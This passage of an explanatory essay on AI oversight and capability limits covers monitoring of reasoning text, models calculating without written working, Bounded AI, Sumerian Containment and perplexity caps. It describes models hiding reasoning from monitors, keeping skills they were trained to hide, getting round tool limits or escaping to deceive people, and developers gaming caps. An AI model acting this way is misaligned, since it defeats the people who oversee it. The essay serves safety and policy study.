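DeepSeek reduced language mixing with a simple reward based on the share of words in the intended language. If that language was English, reasoning with 900 English words out of 1,000 would earn 0.9. The reward made the text easier to read but the model slightly less capable, so a developer interested only in test scores would have a small reason to leave it out. It also measures only which language the words are in, and reasoning entirely in English can still omit the real reason for an answer.

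Another useful measurement is how easily a model can change its reasoning text when told to, for example by avoiding certain words. If it can do so and still solve the problem, the original wording was probably not essential to the computation. Early in 2026 this seemed reassuringly difficult. Shivam reports success rates between 0.1% and about 15% for 13 models in *Future AI models may lie to appear safe in tests*. According to Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’*, OpenAI's later GPT-6 Astra succeeded 60.9% of the time on reasoning of about 1,000 tokens, compared with 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol. These tests don't measure how often models change their reasoning text in this way in ordinary use.

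In December 2026 AISI published *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, based on its pre-release tests of new models. The technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), concludes that many properties overseers rely on are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected.

AISI tested how much mathematics models can do without written working, which bears directly on the argument that long calculations have to pass through the text. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while the earlier models AISI tested could manage only problems that would take about six minutes. In Conjecture's terms, all of that unwritten calculation is a leak. A model that can do so much without writing may not depend on the readable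 reasoning it produces for an easier task, such as checking a prescription. AISI still considers monitoring useful, but sees no sign that the trend will reverse by itself.

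## Holding ability at a human level, and what it costs

A model's abilities matter more the less an overseer can learn from its written reasoning. Conjecture wanted its systems to stay within the human range of ability, partly to limit the harm from anything an overseer missed. But "human-level" has several meanings, and a system can be within the human range in one sense and far outside it in another.

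### Floors and ceilings

Developers use "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) to mean, roughly, a system that is at least as good as people at everything they do, which makes human ability a floor. Conjecture needs human ability to be a ceiling, so that the system is no better than people at anything, because laws and workplace procedures may fail when a system does something no person could.

AI systems tend to exceed the top of the human range at some tasks long before they reach the bottom of it at others. *Bounded AI might be viable*, an essay Mateusz wrote at Convergence Analysis in March 2025, gives examples from that time. OpenAI's o1 answered PhD-level questions competently but couldn't play perfect tic-tac-toe, even after someone explained how. OpenAI's research tool Deep Research failed to add four-digit numbers, which the older GPT-4o did easily. Newer models may well have overcome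 these failures, but the examples show that a system's ability at one task can be a poor guide to its ability at another.

People's abilities are more closely linked than an AI system's, so an average score is a better guide to what a person can do. Suppose an exam for pharmacists has one paper on drug interactions and one on advising patients. A person who averages 70% probably did fairly well on both. An AI system could get the same average by scoring 100% on drug interactions and 40% on advising patients. It would then outperform most pharmacists on the first but be unsafe to use for the second. A builder therefore needs a capability profile, which gives the system's level on each ability separately.

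Capping each ability at a human level may not keep the whole system in the human range. If each cap is set at the best that any person has managed, one system could be both a leading virologist and a leading fraudster. Few if any people have combined those skills, so institutions have little experience of dealing with someone who has both.

A model's abilities also depend on what people connect it to. Mateusz distinguishes the model from the joint system, which includes its tools, the software that lets it act, and any monitoring. Tools can extend the profile, and monitoring can shrink it. Extra copies can also extend it, besides making the system harder to predict. If a model solves a certain kind of problem on 5% of attempts, 50 independent attempts will include at least one success 92% of the time. A system that can reliably recognise the right answer therefore becomes good at these problems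 without any change to the model. This means a limit measured on the model alone could be badly wrong once customers use it.

### A theorem about the floor

Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning*, proved that no AI system can have all three of the properties in their title. They define these strictly:

- An accurate system never gives a wrong answer, though it may say "don't know".
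- A group of people trust a system if they assume that it is accurate.
- A human-level system has some chance of solving every problem for which a person has a provably correct solution.

The proof adapts work by Kurt Gödel and Alan Turing in the 1930s. Suppose a system A has the task of determining whether computer programs will finish or run forever. In the simplest case, A always returns an answer, and always returns the same answer to the same question. We can then write a program G that queries A about whether G will finish. If A returns "yes", G runs forever. If A returns anything else, G stops at once.

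1. If A said that G finishes, G would run forever and A would be wrong. An accurate A therefore never says this.
2. If A said that G runs forever, G would stop at once and A would be wrong again. So A has to say "don't know".
3. G then stops. Anyone who trusts A can work this out in advance, and so can solve a problem that A can't.

Giving an accurate system more time doesn't help much. For any number of steps *T*, Panigrahy and Sharan construct a program that does not finish within *T* steps, and a short proof that it doesn't. An accurate system has to answer "don't know" about this program unless it runs for almost *T* steps. They also considered a system that estimates probabilities and only has to come within 0.25 of the true values. If such a system always finishes, there is still a program that provably stops at least 99% of the time but for which the system never gives an estimate.

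The theorem has little bearing on ordinary work because its problems refer to the system that has to solve them. Panigrahy and Sharan accept that an accurate, trusted system could still solve a vast number of interesting problems. The theorem also doesn't show that people reason better than machines, since a second AI system that assumed A was accurate could solve G by the same three steps. People can face similar problems. For example, nobody can give a correct yes-or-no answer to "Will you answer no to this question?"

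The theorem largely does not apply to cognitive emulation. A CoEm has to stay below a maximum level of ability rather than reach a minimum one, and it is deliberately designed without perfect accuracy because it is supposed to make human mistakes. The theorem matters more to anyone who hopes for a perfect checker of AI-written code. Under mild conditions, it also covers the question of whether a program will ever do something harmful, so an accurate and trusted checker will have to leave undecided some cases that people can settle.

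### Bounded AI

Mateusz's essay proposes Bounded AI in case people can neither slow AI down nor learn to align arbitrarily powerful systems in time. The builder allows high levels of the abilities a job requires, but limits other abilities that would make the system dangerous when combined with them. Mateusz conjectures that some capability profiles are useful without being dangerous, and calls this range the "Goldilocks Zone of Capabilities".

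This limit is looser than Conjecture's because it allows superhuman ability within a chosen field. Mateusz's example of a system already in the zone is AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins. AlphaFold is very useful to biologists and could hardly cause a global catastrophe on its own, but it doesn't work the way a biologist does, and its ability isn't limited to a biologist's level.

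The builder also has to consider how large the system's effects could become, both inside and outside its field of work, and whether people could interrupt them in time. The less certain the builder is about how large the effects could become, the more the builder needs a reliable way to interrupt them. Limits should be stricter outside the field because people usually have less control there.

One of Mateusz's examples is a laboratory assistant that looks for new drugs. It reads the literature, sets up computer searches for promising molecules, and tests them in glassware or on organoids, which are small lab-grown imitations of organs. Its risks and safeguards fit the four questions roughly as follows:

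| | How large could the effects be? | How could people interrupt them? |
|---|---|---|
| Inside the laboratory | A reaction could damage equipment, or an overeager search could settle on a harmful drug | A person or a non-AI program assesses every experiment before it starts |
| Outside the laboratory | A harmful drug could reach patients | Long trials on animals and people come first |

The assistant also favours drugs similar to ones people have already tested. This resembles the KL penalty and the quantiliser, which keep a system close to familiar actions, and it has the same drawback, because the best drug may be unlike any known one. Finally, the builder forbids the assistant from having a good understanding of human psychology and society, which would help it manipulate people, or the computer skills to copy itself elsewhere.

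The first of these would be hard to enforce. Medical papers describe how drugs change people's moods and why patients stop taking their pills, so an assistant that understood them would learn some psychology. It also has internet access, so it could look up much of what its builders had left out. A commenter on the essay doubted more generally that anyone yet knows how to build a system that reasons very well in a narrow field but can't reason about how to take over the world.

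Mateusz also says that a builder has to understand a field well enough to bound a system's effects in it, which rules out handing over AI safety research as a whole. This conflicts with Conjecture's plan, since it wanted CoEms mainly to speed up that research. Mateusz would allow bounded systems to do the parts of the research that people can reliably check. Conjecture would presumably reply that its systems would be constantly supervised, but supervising research is difficult when experts disagree about what counts as progress.

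### Ways to impose a limit

The most direct way to keep an ability out of a system is never to teach it. Mateusz suggests that developers could train a model for drug research without the knowledge of politics and society that would help it persuade people. Conjecture's Empty Language Models would take the same idea further by starting with no facts at all. The strangest version is a scheme that Mateusz calls Sumerian Containment:

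1. Developers translate a large body of scientific text into Sumerian, a language that died out thousands of years ago, and train a scientist AI only on the translation.
2. They train a second, less capable AI to translate the scientist's Sumerian into English, but only when the text is about medical research.
3. People communicate with the scientist only through the translator.

The scientist would have to trick the translator before it could manipulate anyone else. If it escaped, it would struggle to deceive people online, and unexplained Sumerian would give it away. Mateusz doesn't necessarily take the scheme seriously, and a system capable of original science might well learn English after escaping. The scheme still shows how a gap in knowledge can make a system easier to catch, even when it doesn't make the system harmless.

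Builders can also add limits after training by restricting a model's tools or having a monitor block certain actions. Mateusz points out that these limits work only if the model lacks the skill to get round them, so they can't replace limits on the model itself. Training a model to perform badly would be an even weaker limit, because the model may keep the skill without showing it, as the chess network Maia-2 did.

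A third approach is to prove that a limit holds. Keep The Future Human's *Engineering the future*, a chapter of a longer work by the physicist Anthony Aguirre, argues that a system that acts on its own should come with guarantees about what it can do. Aguirre defines a guarantee as a probability and a reason to believe it, like the guarantees engineers provide for aircraft and other dangerous machines. The strongest reason would be a mathematical proof, for example that a person can always switch the system off. Programmers can already prove simple properties of short programs, and Aguirre hopes that AI will help them do so for much larger programs. The theorem about A and G doesn't rule that out, because a builder needs only a proof for one program designed to be provable, not a method that works for every program.

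None of these methods requires a system to reason as people do. A builder could leave knowledge out of a system, restrict its tools and prove that its off switch works even if its thinking were nothing like a person's.

### A limit based on predicting text

In November 2026, OpenAI proposed that AI companies agree to limit how capable superintelligence becomes "relative to people". The proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*, is by the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman. They argue that even a perfectly aligned system "vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control" (quoted in Mint's *'People must remain in control of future'*). A developer would have to show that its safeguards were good enough before passing each limit. The limits could rise as safety methods improved and as people became more capable.

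These limits would be above the human range, whereas Conjecture wanted its systems to stay within it. They also restrict only a system's ability, so a system could meet them without reasoning anything like a person.

The proposed yardstick is perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had argued for it eight days earlier in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026). Perplexity is e raised to the power of the model's average loss on text it has not seen, where the loss is the same one developers use to train an imitator. If the model gives every correct token a probability of one quarter, its perplexity is 4, the same as if it were guessing at random among four options. Lower perplexity means better prediction, so a limit would forbid developers to go below a certain value.

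Perplexity therefore measures how well a model imitates the people who wrote the text, not how it compares with people at any task. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky remarked that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which perplexity values. In 2023, Conjecture had made much the same complaint about scaling trends. Someone would still have to decide which perplexity value means a model is too far beyond people.

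Jared Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He welcomed the data and published Anthropic's own, but argued that a limit based on loss has serious drawbacks, mainly that loss does not reflect later reinforcement learning. The Chinese technology site IT之家, in *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, gives the figures Kaplan used to illustrate this. The ability scores come from Anthropic's internal version of an index that combines many tests.

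| | Loss | Ability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which was considerably more capable. Three versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet, from 3.5 to 3.7, likewise had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140.

Kaplan also warned that developers who couldn't improve prediction would rely more on reinforcement learning, where a flawed reward can teach a model to pursue a high score instead of the intended goal. If Cohen and Hutter are right about imitators, a limit on perplexity alone would restrict the safer stage of training but not the more dangerous one. But Kaplan accepts that models with stronger initial training can do more reasoning without writing it down, so a limit on perplexity might help keep written reasoning informative.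 OpenAI wants the first test for going further to be how well people can monitor a model.

Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, examined a simple version of the limit in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*. They pointed out that a developer could cheat by making a model that never produces the letter Z. The model would give some correct tokens a probability of zero, so its perplexity would be infinite, but it could still be extremely capable. Auditors would notice that trick but might miss subtler ones. Developers would also keep discovering better training methods that the limit stopped them from using, and could advance very quickly if anyone relaxed it. Larsen and colleagues still favour the proposal, because a delay is useful even if developers later recover some of the lost progress, and because companies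 could improve an imperfect standard once they had one.

Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimated how much the limit would slow progress. Among reasoning models that anyone can download, ability at a given perplexity has risen about 52% as fast as the best models' overall ability, with a margin of error from 35% to 75%. If the same were true of the leading companies' models, which Ivanov thinks is far from certain, the limit could at most roughly halve the speed of progress, and it would not hold ability at a human level or any other fixed level.

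Limits on computing power, another common suggestion, have a similar weakness. Kaplan disclosed that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10<sup>26</sup> arithmetic operations to train, so a limit at that figure would not have affected them. Kaplan wants several measures instead of a single threshold, including ability tests after all training is complete, direct tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and outside auditors based inside the companies. Kaplan also suggests that a company wait before using a new model to help build its successor.

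### Arriving too late

When Conjecture published its proposal in 2023, several commenters thought that CoEms would come too late to matter. One said that a company starting from scratch would need a huge miracle to finish in time, even if it aimed only to be within five years of the best AI, and would have liked the project better seven years earlier. Another expected CoEms to be harder to build than any other kind of AGI. This commenter thought that some other system would be the first to help much with alignment, and that a dangerous one would soon follow. Researchers would then have to use the first system or wait for CoEms to catch up.

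One reader offered the sequencing of the human genome as a counterexample, because a rival project started nearly seven years after the first and finished at about the same time. The rival caught up by using a different, faster technology, whereas Conjecture described its own method as "a slower path to get to AGI".

The other historical objection was that hand-built reasoning had already lost to learning once, before researchers turned to opaque networks. This objection has gained support since 2023. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best scores on its index of abilities began to rise about 90% faster in April 2024. The change roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models and with developers' growing use of reinforcement learning. On Anthropic's index, o3 scores 22 points higher than GPT-4o but is almost no better at predicting human text, and Lorica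 (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, attributes much of that gain to reinforcement learning. DeepSeek valued this kind of training because it could find ways of reasoning that people don't use.

Progress in the earlier stage has resumed too. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI's models predicted text only slightly better in late 2025 than GPT-4 had almost three years before, but have improved much more since. Pachocki expects AI to help produce fundamental advances in training methods as soon as 2027, according to Reuters' *OpenAI scientist proposes industry AI limits tied to model intelligence metric*. A proposal that was already late in 2023 has therefore fallen further behind, and the gap may widen faster from now on.

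Opaque training brought large gains quickly, so a company that gave it up would have had to accept much weaker systems for years. This record isn't a fair test of cognitive emulation, because nobody has put comparable money or effort into it. Conjecture's December 2024 roadmap described no method for the emulation phase itself, and Leahy stopped being the company's chief executive in 2026.

A company that is always two years behind its rivals still improves every year, and its customers eventually get what the rivals' customers had. But a company that stops at human level falls further behind for as long as its rivals keep improving. Conjecture's route would involve a long delay followed by a permanent stop at human level.

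### Where human-level skill is enough

Customers may not need more than human ability. People do nearly all the paid work that AI might take over, so a system with ordinary human skill is good enough to do it. A pharmacy that wants prescriptions checked at night could use a CoEm that checks them as well as a pharmacist does. Aguirre argues similarly that science already has plenty of biologists and physicists, and that better tools could bring out their talent without running large numbers of artificial ones.

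The argument works best where a customer wants a job done to a known standard, and is much weaker where customers compete. A drug company gains little from finding molecules that its rivals' chemists could also find. Even the pharmacy would be under pressure if another chain's system missed a tenth as many dangerous doses, unless that system also made strange errors and the pharmacy could persuade insurers or regulators that these mattered.

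Much of AI's commercial appeal comes from its speed and the ability to run many copies, both of which a builder may have to restrict to keep a CoEm within human limits. A CoEm that worked at human speed would have to compete mainly by costing less than an employee's salary and being available at all hours. The market for such a system could still be large, but it would be smaller than the one unrestricted systems are competing for.

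One commenter on Conjecture's proposal suggested finding out why companies choose dangerous systems. In early 2023 Microsoft released a search chatbot, nicknamed Sydney, that started a race with Google. The commenter's questions for the people involved were who had argued for the release, why internal checks had not stopped it, and what would have persuaded them to release a CoEm instead. Safety researchers could then design bounded products around what those people wanted. This is sensible advice, although Microsoft may have chosen Sydney simply because no CoEm was available.

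### Rules that favour bounded systems

Another commenter asked Conjecture whether, if its systems couldn't compete, it was relying on lawmakers to ban the alternatives. Aguirre would more or less answer yes. Aguirre wants governments to block AI that is highly autonomous, highly general and highly capable all at once, and to allow systems that lack at least one of these properties. Aguirre calls the permitted systems Tool AI, and they include general ones "at human but not superhuman level". Companies would then invest in improving and specialising these systems, and bounded systems would no longer have to compete with unbounded ones.

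Aguirre thinks people would lose surprisingly little, because they have barely begun to use what existing AI can do. But cures for diseases would take longer, which Aguirre calls "a real cost". The argument for accepting the delay is that people could still build more powerful systems later, once someone could guarantee their safety, whereas a catastrophe could not be undone. Almost everyone would still benefit from those later systems, except people who had died in the meantime of diseases that could have been cured. The argument therefore depends on how likely a catastrophe is and how long the wait would last. Aguirre's answer to whether society could manage even the permitted systems is "a clear...maybe".

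Rules of this kind would be hard to write. Mateusz lists the problems critics found with Karnofsky's Tool AI, and two apply here. Autonomous systems are often more useful, which tempts people to break the rules. And where the boundary is vague, developers can satisfy the wording while building what the rules were meant to prevent. A rule against exceeding human level would be particularly vague because "human level" can mean so many things.

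A company that holds back alone puts itself at a competitive disadvantage. OpenAI said that it had paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September 2026 for safety and security work, at a "real competitive cost", according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). It wants shared standards partly so that more careful companies don't lose ground. Mateusz had written in early 2025 that the biggest AI companies were not interested in systems that are safe because they are bounded. OpenAI's proposal moves slightly away from that position, but the company still thinks it imperative to build smarter AI.

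Countries face the same problem. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* argues that the United States would lose less of its lead in a slowdown than many people think. It estimates that Chinese developers are six or seven months behind and would be 13 or 14 months behind if they couldn't learn from American models and methods. If American companies held each new model back for another six months, Chinese companies would have to wait longer to learn from it, so the gap might hardly change.

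That is encouraging for a temporary pause or a slower pace. It is much less encouraging for stopping at human level, because Chinese developers could continue past that point and a 14-month lead would run out. A lasting ceiling would need an agreement that included China, or some reason for Chinese developers to want the same ceiling. Mateusz hopes that a convincing demonstration would supply such a reason by showing that bounded systems can deliver most of the benefits with little loss of profit. AlphaFold demonstrates this for one narrow task, but nobody has yet demonstrated it for a system that does a whole job as a person would.
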